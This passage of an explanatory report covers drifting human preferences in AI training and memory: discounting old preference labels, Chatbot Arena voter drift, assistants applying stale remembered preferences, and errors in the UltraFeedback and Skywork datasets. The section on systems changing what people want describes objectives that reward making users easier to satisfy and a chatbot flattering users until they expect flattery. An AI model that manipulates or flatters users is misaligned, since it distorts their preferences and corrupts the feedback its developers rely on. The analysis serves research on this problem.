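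Knowing *B* is the least realistic condition. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) describes methods that work without it in bandit problems, where a system repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result. Those methods can adjust as new results arrive, but an archive of old judgments provides no new results. The practical substitute is to hold out the newest judgments and choose the discount that produces the model that best predicts them.

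Dated text provides some evidence for this approach. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares language models trained on all web text up to a given year with models trained on only the last five years, and measures how well each predicts the next year's text. Neither choice was always better, but the one that did better on the most recent yearly test was the better choice in 97% of cases.

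### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tried the method on a small artificial problem with eight parameters and 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. The true preferences stayed fixed for the first third of the steps, rotated gradually during the second, and stayed fixed during the last. The rotation adds up to a budget of about 3.1, for which the formula gives a discount of about 0.94.

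NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of current preferences correctly for any discount from 0.5 to 0.97. The sliding window was about as accurate when it covered the last 33 steps, but less accurate when it was long enough to include conflicting judgments. The wide range of workable discounts could help developers who can't calculate the right one, but the range may be narrower for chatbots. A discount of 0.5 leaves only about 60 effective comparisons, which can be enough only because there are so few parameters to learn, and a chatbot's preferences are far more complicated.

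They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a Meta chatbot, on three datasets with artificial changes:

| Material | Labels at first | Labels at the end | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions about global issues | Answers from the United States | Answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil | Gradual |
| Prompts and responses from UltraFeedback | Choices of one reward model, PairRM | Choices of another, ArmoRM | Sudden |
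| The harmless part of Anthropic's dataset | ArmoRM's helpfulness score | ArmoRM's safety score | Sudden or gradual |

The baselines were DPO, its variant IPO, and DPO with the time step written into the prompt. On the survey questions, NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final country's preferences, compared with about 55% for the baselines. Adding the time step to the prompt barely helped. On Anthropic's conversations, NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points when preferences changed gradually.

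For the sudden changes, Son and colleagues varied when the change happened and what share of the labels it reversed. NS-DPO's lead reached about 20 points when nearly all the labels reversed late in the period. Ordinary DPO learned the old preferences in these cases because most of the data reflected them. With a change at step 81 of 100, four-fifths of the labels are old, but a discount factor of 0.95 gives the new ones 65% of the weight.

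Smaller changes in preferences produced smaller benefits. Son and colleagues write that the two methods perform about equally when no more than 70% of the labels reverse, although NS-DPO was ahead at 70% on Anthropic's conversations when the change came late. Reversing even 70% of preferences would be a drastic change. For example, when OpenAI revises its safety rules, a refusal is still a better response than working malware.

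The test on Anthropic's conversations also gave NS-DPO information that the baselines didn't have. Son and colleagues calculated its discount from the date of the change, which gives about 0.76 for a change at step 81. A developer who knows that date could delete the older labels, but Son and colleagues didn't test a sliding window on any of the language models. The switch from helpfulness to safety also changes the question being asked rather than anyone's opinion. Meta trained a separate reward model for each of those two questions.

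They also ran NS-DPO on UltraFeedback without any change in preferences, and it matched DPO. They conclude that developers can use it safely even when they don't know whether preferences have drifted. But the test could easily have missed the accuracy lost by discounting old judgments. A single reward model had labeled all 10,000 pairs, so the labels were far more consistent than human ones, and with 500 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points.

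All of the drift in these experiments was simulated. The survey answers came from people, but the drift in them came from gradually replacing Americans' answers with Germans', not from anyone changing their mind. Every result measures how well the trained model ranks pairs of existing responses, not whether people liked what it wrote. A later paper, *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025), uses an age-based weight in DPO for a different problem, in which a user's intentions change during one long conversation.

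### Evidence from dated human judgments

The closest real test of discounting is older than RLHF and comes from film recommendations. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Yehuda Koren studied how to predict ratings in a large Netflix dataset, where every rating has a date and users' tastes change. Giving less weight to older ratings was already common. Koren found that this didn't work and that predictions improved as he discounted older ratings less, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Time effects in recommendations* (2009).

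According to Communications of the ACM, he explained that underweighting old ratings loses too much valuable information. He instead modeled the changes, with one component for a user's lasting tastes and another for temporary effects, so that an old rating could still help to estimate the lasting part. *Time-aware Collaborative Filtering with the Piecewise Decay Function* (2010) partly contradicts his view, reporting that a rating's influence generally decreases with age. It also reports that several experiments had found benefits from using the dates, but that researchers had chosen their decay curves by intuition. It instead fits a three-phase curve to the data.

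A film recommender predicts each user's own tastes, often from a small number of ratings, so losing the old ones makes its predictions worse. A chatbot developer usually pools judgments from thousands of people and may be able to spare some. But Koren's result shows that even when preferences have really drifted, discounting old judgments is justified only if they mislead more than they inform.

Newer evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose one, call a tie or call both bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. They measured two kinds of drift that would matter for discounting, though they didn't test discounting itself.

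People became much harder to satisfy. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% over the whole period, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise was similar (1.90 points) when Chen and colleagues compared each voter only with themselves, so new voters can't explain all of it. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts also made little difference.

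Relative preferences hardly changed. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in total.

A developer who discounted these comparisons would therefore have lost data for little benefit. Labels such as "acceptable" do need adjusting, because the same answer was more likely to fail in 2024 than in 2023, but correcting them can work better than discounting them. Chen and colleagues used other pairs of unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted that amount. This reduced the average upward trend for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19 without discarding any votes.

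The stable rankings are limited evidence that preferences stayed the same. They are averages over many pairs of models, so opposite changes could cancel out. The stronger model's share also fell in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes. Voters wrote their own prompts, so they never judged the same two answers twice. They could, for example, come to prefer shorter answers without changing which model usually wins.

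Chatbot Arena originally ranked language models with Elo ratings, which come from chess and give recent games more weight because players improve or decline. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research organization behind the site, describes the switch to a Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't favor recent votes. A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve with practice, so the usual reason for favoring recent games doesn't apply to it.

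### When the system changes what people want

Discounting assumes that newer preferences are better targets. Carroll and colleagues challenge this assumption because the system may have caused the preferences to change. They extend the standard mathematical model of a system that acts over time, which has states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their version adds a set of possible "cognitive states", written θ, which cover a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change both the outside world and θ.

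The same action can now have several scores, and the developer has to choose which one counts. Scoring each action by the person's preferences at that moment gives the first total below, and scoring everything by their final preferences gives the second:

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have had the system done nothing. They consider a simple setting in which a person can switch from one set of preferences to another but not back. They prove that maximizing the first total in this setting eventually favors influence if the changed person gives higher scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever would. In Bob's case, the first total favors influence from the third conspiracy theory on. The second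 total favors it immediately, because Bob's original objection no longer counts.

Scoring by the person's original preferences isn't safe either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An assistant that follows his original preferences pushes him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he gets.

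They compare eight objectives in all:

| Preferences that score each action | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The person's at that moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | Can trap people in old views, or push them into a life they come to hate |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on that path, and can still influence them |
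| The person's at that moment, with a ban on influence | May leave doing nothing as the only option |
| The person's at that moment, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still rewards clickbait |
| One set that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| All sets the person might come to have, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

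NS-DPO doesn't fit neatly into any row. Son and colleagues place it closest to the seventh and third rows: the seventh because they treat present preferences as the correct ones, and the third because future users will get a model trained on preferences from their past. It also learns from a fixed file of judgments, so the model can't change the people who made them during a single training run.

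The danger comes from repeating the cycle. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users until they expect flattery, and the developer collects their new judgments for the next version. Those judgments get full weight, while the ones made before the flattery lose weight. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the older judgments are down to a tenth of their original weight after 45 steps. Ordinary pooling would have kept this record of what people wanted earlier. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that retraining doesn't necessarily help someone whose views a system has already locked in, because the person may just ask for more of the same.

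Not all influence is bad. Chatbot Arena's voters may have become harder to please because they had used better models, though the data doesn't record what else they had used. If so, AI systems changed the voters' preferences, but few people would want developers to go back to the standards of 2023. Developers can't distinguish this kind of change from the effects of flattery by dates alone.

### Which changes justify a discount

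Discounting old judgments is most clearly justified when preferences have changed in a real and lasting way, either gradually or at a date the developer doesn't know. If the developer knows the date, as with a revised rule, finding the affected judgments and relabeling or removing them is better. A discount treats all judgments of the same age alike, so it would also weaken those the new rule doesn't affect.

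Discounting makes estimates less precise when raters are inconsistent but their preferences haven't changed. If people choose A 80% of the time this year and last year, the old answers contain no more errors than the new ones, so discounting them corrects nothing. With 1,000 judgments spread evenly over 100 steps, a discount factor of 0.95 per step would raise the standard error on that 80% from 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points. Discounting also handles temporary changes poorly, because it gives the most weight to a passing mood while it lasts. *Moral Change or Noise?* makes these distinctions when discussing the method of Son and colleagues. It suggests reweighting judgments when changes are legitimate and using noise-tolerant training methods when they are random, but warns that choices alone often don't reveal which kind of change a developer has.

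A developer can check for drift before discounting old judgments. Current raters could judge 400 old pairs and 400 recent ones of similar difficulty, without knowing which are which. If they match the stored label 68% of the time for both sets, the check shows no sign of drift. If they match it 68% of the time for recent pairs but only 55% for old ones, the gap is about four times its standard error, and the old pairs where they disagreed with the stored label may show what has changed.

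## Assistants with memory: old user preferences applied to new requests

Old preferences can also affect new answers without any training. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude save notes on what each user has told them and give those notes to the model in later conversations. The notes come from the same user who gets the answer, so the system doesn't have to average her preferences with anyone else's. But she may have stated them months ago, while asking for something different.

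### How an assistant remembers a preference

Suppose a user asks for advice on cycling gear and mentions that she loves riding her bike to work. A typical memory system then works like this:

1. A language model picks out details that may be useful later and writes them down as notes, such as "enjoys cycling to work every day".
2. The system stores each note with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
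3. Months later, the user asks how to get to the office this week. The system computes an embedding for this request too, and retrieves the notes with the most similar embeddings.
4. It adds those notes to the model's input, along with the request and some instructions on using memories, and the model writes an answer.

Saving notes about a user's preferences doesn't change the model's weights, so correcting a note takes seconds, while undoing a preference a developer has trained into the model takes more training. But the notes are only part of the input, and the model can ignore them or rely on them too much.

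ChatGPT can keep a list of saved memories or continually update a broader summary of remembered information, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude adds to its memory during a conversation and keeps short files that users can read, edit or delete, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains. Removing a detail completely can take several steps. For example, deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use remembered information to improve its models if the user has allowed this in settings, so a preference stated for personal use can affect training.

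The note about cycling can lead to a bad answer in two ways. If the user has broken her leg since it was saved, the note is outdated. If she still cycles every day but asks how to get to the office with her visiting father, who doesn't cycle, the note is correct but doesn't apply. Changing the note fixes the first problem but would be a mistake in the second case, because she will be cycling again tomorrow.

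### When the preference no longer holds

The broken leg comes from Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, a test of whether assistants notice that something they remember is out of date. It contains 400 scenarios in which a later message undermines an earlier one without openly contradicting it. In a direct conflict, both messages concern the same fact. For instance, a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In a propagated conflict, a change in one part of the user's life affects another, as a broken leg affects a commute. Chao and colleagues hid the two messages in a long history of mostly unrelated conversations and tested each system in three ways:

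| Test | Sample question | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| State resolution | Does the user still commute by bike? | Recognize that the old information is out of date |
| Premise resistance | Since the user rides every day, can you plan her bike maintenance? | Correct the assumption that she is riding |
| Policy adaptation | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | Suggest something other than cycling |

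These are the results for some of the systems, averaged over the two kinds of conflict:

| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| LightMem (memory system using GPT-4o-mini) | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
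| CUPMem (memory system using GPT-4o-mini) | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini scored highest among the models without a memory system. It usually identified old facts as outdated, but it still answered most questions that assumed those facts were true as if they were. It scored lower on propagated conflicts than on direct ones in every test.

Some of the low scores may reflect strict marking. Someone with a broken leg may still want her bike serviced, so a maintenance plan that doesn't mention the leg isn't necessarily a bad answer. Some of the conflicts are also based on weak evidence. In one, a user who is used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on a trip. Every scenario also contains a conflict, so a system could score well by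 treating everything in its memory as unreliable.

The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer systems have done better. *TRACE* (2026) reports scores of about 90% on propagated conflicts with a Gemini model, though its set-up was different. According to OpenAI's own figures, cited in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's memory score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1% between 2025 and 2026, and its score for following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%.

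### Revising notes when new evidence arrives

LightMem often retrieved the new information but didn't use it. On the policy adaptation questions, it retrieved the new evidence 67.8% of the time, but its answers still failed in 78.6% of those cases. Chao and colleagues traced part of the problem to an earlier stage. When the new message arrived, the three old notes that LightMem looked up included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those outdated notes for an update, so the old and new notes both stayed in memory.

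CUPMem, their own prototype, tries to settle such conflicts when it writes to memory. With the cyclist, it would work roughly as follows:

1. It reads the new conversation and records a change in her health.
2. It looks for old notes about her health and about anything her health might affect, such as commuting or exercise.
3. A language model decides whether to keep each of these notes, replace it, mark it as stale or mark the current situation as unknown. "Cycles to work" becomes stale. How she travels now is unknown, because she hasn't said.
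4. Later answers can rely only on notes that are still active. If she asks something that assumes she is riding, the system blocks that assumption.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from the two tests that mention the old information. On policy adaptation, where nothing in the question indicates that anything has changed, CUPMem reached only 37.5%, well below Gemini's score with the full history. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so a stronger one might make better use of the same notes.

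### Correct notes, outdated answers

An answer can depend on an old fact without mentioning it. For example, a commute plan that tells the cyclist to leave home at 8:40 may assume a 20-minute bike ride. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, show that this makes outdated assumptions hard to catch. They had GPT-5.5 list the assumptions in draft answers to STALE's questions and check them against memory. The model caught the outdated assumption in 88% of state resolution cases and all premise resistance cases, but in only 38% of policy adaptation cases.

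Sun and He's system therefore also works in the other direction, listing what has changed about the user and checking whether the draft is consistent with each change. In the latest version, a language model has to support each change with two quotations from the user's history, and ordinary code confirms that the quotation about the new situation is more recent. On STALE, answers based on retrieval alone scored 39.5%. An earlier version of the checker raised this to 68.6% and the latest one to 73.6%. The five-point gain between the two versions came almost entirely from premise resistance and policy adaptation.

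Sun and He's clearest evidence that a correct memory isn't enough comes from HorizonBench, a set of simulated users whose preferences change. They gave the model a memory that correctly recorded both the old and new preference for each change. Its answers followed the current preference in 30.8% of 120 cases and the old one in 29%. After the system checked the drafts against the list of changes and rewrote them, these figures were 45.8% and 20%. A control that checked the drafts without the list followed the current preference in 41.7% of cases, so most of the benefit came from checking the draft rather than from the list.

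### When the preference holds but doesn't apply

In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested cases like the cyclist's trip with her father. They used GPT-5.5 to generate 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user has the same preference and makes the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of the situations. In one pair, a user who likes mouth-numbingly spicy food asks what to order at a noodle place. He is eating alone in the first situation, and in the second he is sharing his bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

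Lu and colleagues tested eight models in two ways. Sometimes the model chose from four replies, which were the same in both situations. At other times it wrote its own answer. The table shows four of the models:

| Model | Chose a suitable reply in both situations | Wrote a suitable answer in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
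| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn when picking from a list of four replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may treat a remembered preference as a requirement and look for a way to satisfy it. A list of replies may help by showing that the preference can be set aside.

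The two ways of testing aren't directly comparable, because Lu and colleagues graded written answers more strictly. An AI judge failed a pair if the second answer relied on the preference, even implicitly. They also left out pairs where an answer covered both possibilities, such as "very hot if you're alone, mild if you're sharing", though many users would find such an answer helpful. Two people agreed almost perfectly about when the preferences applied, but they checked a revised sample, not the pairs given to the models.

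Even so, the notes influenced the answers. Six models' average scores for using the preference in the wrong situation ranged from 65 to 84 on a scale of 0 to 100. When Lu and colleagues removed the notes, the scores fell to between 7 and 16.

Better search wouldn't solve this problem, because a note about spicy food is relevant to any question about what to order, whoever is sharing the meal. When Lu and colleagues gave a classifier only the preference and the request, it recommended using the preference in both situations for 99.4% of pairs. Telling models that a preference can be true without applying helped somewhat, raising GPT-6 Astra's rate of suitable written answers from 17.9% to 26.8%. But when the models chose from the four replies, seven of the eight also became less likely to use the preference where it did apply.

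### What people think of answers built on their own memories

In PairPref, the researchers decided when a preference should apply, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports what users themselves preferred. For the second paper, 87 people used their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent questions, then added recent events from their lives. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with nine retrieved notes and one without any. Participants picked the answer they would rather receive. The instructions for using the notes varied. "Conservative" instructions allowed the model to use them only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, "ordinary" ones asked it to use them where relevant, and "aggressive" ones encouraged it to use them whenever possible.

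| Instructions | Preferred the answer without memory | Preferred the answer with memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40.6% | 43.3% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 49.3% | 34.6% | 16.2% |

There were 821 judgments in all, so the three-point gap under ordinary instructions could easily be due to chance. The 15-point gap under aggressive instructions is better evidence that people dislike having their personal details worked into everything.

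These percentages don't show how often memory helps in everyday use. From a pool of up to 100 questions per participant, the researchers picked the 15 where the notes changed the answer most. This leaves out questions where memory made little difference and may favor cases where the model overused it. The researchers also told participants that the two answers differed in how they used memory, which could have made them look for that difference.

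Results varied more between models than between instructions. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred Claude's answers with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini's without it by 59.5% to 30.7%. (No mix of the three models' results reproduces the overall figures for ordinary instructions, so the two sets of percentages probably cover different comparisons.)

One participant had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. The answer with memory scheduled the work for noon, when the participant was usually most productive. The participant strongly preferred the answer without memory, which gave a longer general plan. The remembered preference for noon may have been accurate, but a good plan for the day apparently mattered more.

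AI judges are a poor substitute for asking users. Participants had a strong preference on 291 pairs of answers, and they chose the answer with memory in 45.0% of them. On the same pairs, GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time and a public reward model 81.1%, even though both could read the notes. Training an assistant on these judges' labels would probably teach it to use memory too much.

### The same choices three days later

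Ten of the participants came back after three days and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The last column uses the formula for repeated answers to estimate how often people give their usual answer:

| Original preference | Chose the same answer again | Implied rate of giving the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% |
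| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% |

This is a very small sample. Even if all 75 choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 79%, and choices by the same person probably aren't independent. The interval for slight preferences includes 50%, so people may have been guessing when they reported one, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be chance. Some of the 24 changes may not be reversals, because choosing "about the same" the second time would also count as a change. On the other hand, the pairs had unusually large differences, so people might be less consistent about more similar answers.

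The researchers also trained a reward model to predict these choices. Its accuracy on strong preferences was 72.8%, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate. The repeat rate is only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, so there may be more room for improvement than this comparison suggests. In a repeat test, either answer can differ from the user's usual one. A predictor that always gives the usual answer is wrong only when the one recorded choice differs from it, so it could be right up to 85% of the time.

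Few people's tastes change much in three days, so most of these reversals were probably wavering. When a user contradicts a stored preference, a memory system has to distinguish wavering from a change of mind.

### Comparing the remedies

Each of the four common remedies works for some of the cyclist's problems and not for others:

| Remedy | She breaks her leg | She moves 40 km from the office | She is taking her father to the office |
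|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Works well on a note about the injury | Takes effect too early or too late | Doesn't help |
| Asking again | Shows whether she is riding yet | Shows how she travels now | Helps if the question is about this trip |
| Overwriting | Loses a preference she will probably have again | Works if the system connects the move with her commute | Makes a correct memory wrong |
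| Storing the situation | Helps if the note says "when healthy" | Helps if the note mentions the distance | Helps if the note says "when traveling alone" |

**Expiry dates** suit facts with a natural end. OpenAI gives the example of a note that a user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is out of date by Sunday. A gluten allergy doesn't expire, and an assistant that deleted its note of one because the user hadn't mentioned it for a year could harm the user. Age is also a poor guide to which of two conflicting facts is current. *TEPA* (2026) reports that, in a test of simple updated facts, a system that replaced old entries answered 89.0% of questions correctly. A system that kept only recent entries answered 58.0% correctly, about the same as one that kept everything. Gradually discounting old notes, as some training methods do with old judgments, would have the same weakness.

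**Asking again** is the only remedy that gets new information from the user, but people can find the questions annoying. Sun and He's system sometimes answered and then asked the user to confirm something. In cases with no conflict, AI judges from three companies rated 56% to 94% of these questions unnecessary and 10% to 42% intrusive. A version that made corrections but never asked questions scored 72.3% on STALE, compared with 73.6% for the full system. In cases with no conflict, it changed 3% of the answers, while the full system changed 80%. Questions make more sense when a wrong guess would be harmful or hard to undo, as with an allergy or a nonrefundable ticket.

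**Overwriting** works only if the system recognizes that two statements are about the same thing. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with facts such as which team an athlete plays for. One common method replaces an old statement when a new one has a similar embedding. It ranked the current fact first for 85.9% of questions when every statement used the athlete's full name, but for only 51.3% when later statements used a short form such as the surname. The cyclist's case is even harder because "I broke my leg" and "I love riding to work" don't share a name.

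Sorting notes by date avoids this problem but leaves the old versions in the model's input. Murshed compared two systems whose top search result was identical for every question. The model reading the results was up to 65.6 percentage points more accurate with the system that had removed the old versions, at least when the notes didn't show dates. A compromise is to mark old notes as invalid and normally leave them out of the input, but not delete them. The system can then restore the cycling note when the leg heals, or recover a note that it merged with another by mistake.

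Overwriting is also risky when people's preferences vary. If the cyclist prefers short answers 80% of the time, a memory that always keeps her latest choice will misstate her usual preference one time in five. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) tracks style preferences with two averages, one over a recent window and one that gives older conversations gradually less weight. Its method treats a preference as changed only when the gap between the averages is large compared with their usual variation. But it estimates the length a user prefers from the assistant's own earlier replies, so an assistant that tends to write too much could record that the user likes long answers.

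Updates can also arrive in the wrong order or bring back a preference the user has rejected. In the assistant described in the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026), background updates can't overwrite a newer correction, and the system can't automatically restore a rejected preference. Stated preferences take priority over inferred ones, and the current request takes priority over both.

**Storing the situation** with each preference is the best remedy when the preference is still valid. The assistant in *MAESTRO* (2026) records how strong each preference is and which stages of a task it applies to, so a preference about theater seats needn't affect the choice of film. ChatGPT takes a much coarser approach, in which a project can have its own memory, separate from the user's other chats. Neither approach helps if the system fails to retrieve the preference. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026)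 describes two cases in which three memory systems had all stored the relevant preference but none retrieved it. It also reports that preferences carried over from one context into another.

It's also hard to know in advance which details will matter. When the cyclist said she loved riding to work, she had no reason to add "unless my father is with me", and an assistant that guessed at such conditions might guess wrong. A note could at least record what she was asking about at the time, and her new request often supplies the missing details. If she says that her father is coming and doesn't ride, the assistant knows enough to suggest the bus.

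## UltraFeedback and Skywork: correcting and versioning preference datasets

Mistakes in a preference dataset are hard to correct because, by the time anyone finds them, other developers may have copied the data and trained models on it. This happened with UltraFeedback, the public dataset that Geng, Son and their colleagues used in their experiments. GPT-4 produced its labels, so its history is also relevant to whether AI judges can replace inconsistent human raters.

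### A score of 10 beside a negative critique

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 judged the 255,864 responses in two ways. It read all four responses to an instruction together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also read each response alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score of up to 10.

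DPO needs a chosen and a rejected response, so developers had to turn these scores into pairs. A team at Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing models and datasets, used the overall score to train a small chatbot called Zephyr 7B Beta.

Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling tools, found the fault by reading examples. According to its *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, staff sorted the chosen responses by score and noticed that some at the top were bad. They then displayed GPT-4's critiques next to the scores and found that these responses had very negative critiques but usually a score of 10. A 1 recorded as a 10 would explain this. Argilla reported the bug, told the Zephyr team, and narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

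That is less than 1% of the responses, but a response with a false 10 nearly always outranks the other three responses to its prompt. If each of the 2,000 belongs to a different prompt, the wrong response could be marked as chosen for about 3% of prompts. Argilla could catch the mistake because the dataset included both the scores and the critiques that contradicted them, which a file listing only chosen and rejected responses would have omitted.

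### Two editions with different winners

Argilla worked around the faulty scores without waiting to repair them. It ignored the overall score, averaged the four others, and chose the response with the highest average. It picked the rejected response at random from the lower-scoring ones. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, this changed the chosen response for about 30,000 of 63,000 prompts.

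The fault can account for only about a fifteenth of those changes. In most of the others, GPT-4's two ways of scoring had apparently favored different responses, though many were probably close calls. As a result, two files with the same prompts and responses can differ on nearly half of the winners. If a developer reports only that a model was trained on "UltraFeedback", readers cannot tell which labels the developer used.

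Cui and colleagues found that reward models did slightly better with the four separate scores than with the overall score, averaging 71.0% accuracy compared with 69.9% across four datasets of human choices. They suggest that GPT-4 applies a steadier standard when it sees all four responses at once. If this test used the original overall scores, the fault may also have contributed to the difference.

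In December 2023, Argilla released Notus 7B, which it trained from the same starting point as Zephyr and with almost the same method, but on the new pairs:

| Test | Zephyr (original overall scores) | Notus (averaged scores) |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, conversations scored out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate against an older OpenAI model | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| Average of seven academic benchmarks | 52.2 | 52.9 |
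| The same average without TruthfulQA | 51.3 | 52.6 |

Zephyr had performed well despite the faulty scores. The differences are small, and they don't measure the effect of the 2,000 bad labels because Argilla changed so many others at the same time. Changing half of the winners barely changed the model, which would make sense if the two responses in most of those pairs were close in quality.

The last row is there because UltraFeedback had a second problem. It contains all the questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so both chatbots had trained on questions they were also tested on. After researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed this out, Argilla acknowledged that both models' TruthfulQA scores were probably inaccurate. Without that test, Notus's lead nearly doubles. Berenstein (2024), writing for Argilla in *From GPU-poor to data-rich*, explained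 that Zephyr's developers overlooked a bug and that Argilla fixed it but overlooked the TruthfulQA questions. Argilla said it would remove those questions from later releases.

### How Skywork relabeled 40 million pairs

Argilla's staff could read a few hundred examples and fix the rest with a rule. Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI tried to correct 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). The company released the resulting reward models in July 2025.

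Their first stage repeated a cycle eight times and produced about a million labeled pairs:

1. A language model describes each pair. It notes the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, what a good answer would need, and how to judge this particular pair.
2. Human raters use these notes to judge a small share of the pairs. They can consult search engines and AI assistants, and must search the web to check facts, but they make the final decision. The team calls the results gold labels.
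3. The team trains a reward model on AI-labeled pairs and tests it on the gold ones.
4. For each gold pair, the system looks for similar pairs that nobody has checked, and takes more of them where the reward model did badly. If the model gave the human's choice a probability *p* of 0.5 or less, the system takes up to eight. Otherwise it takes up to 8(1 − *p*), rounded up, which is four for *p* = 0.6 and one for *p* = 0.9.
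5. Several language models label the new pairs after reading up to eight similar gold examples. Each model answers more than once, and the team combines the answers within each model and then across models.

Liu and colleagues say that humans checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. The number may have been far lower, since they also report that a group of fewer than 20 raters produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 judgments, which cost 10 to 70 cents each.

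In the second stage, which used no people, the team trained another reward model on the gold labels alone and applied it to the remaining tens of millions of pairs. A pair kept its label if this gold model agreed with it and either the best reward model from the first stage or the AI judges did too. A model counted as agreeing if it scored the chosen response higher by any margin. The team kept about 26 million pairs and discarded the other 14 million. For one experimental model, it reversed labels in the discarded pool and added those pairs back.

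Some discarded pairs had no mistake to correct. In the first stage, raters gave up on pairs they couldn't decide, such as two requests for clarification that differed only in phrasing. They also prioritized objective, uncontroversial questions. The AI classified about three-quarters of the pairs as objective, so the method was used less on matters of taste.

### Quality against quantity

Adding more public data didn't help by itself. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of about 40 existing datasets and another on all of them together. The combined model averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. (The harmless part of Anthropic's data came last with 44.8, which fits the earlier audit of its labels.)

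They then compared several ways of cleaning an early collection of 16 million pairs. These are average benchmark scores during the first stage:

| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Disputed pairs removed, AI only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Disputed pairs reversed and put back, AI only | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Disputed pairs removed, with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
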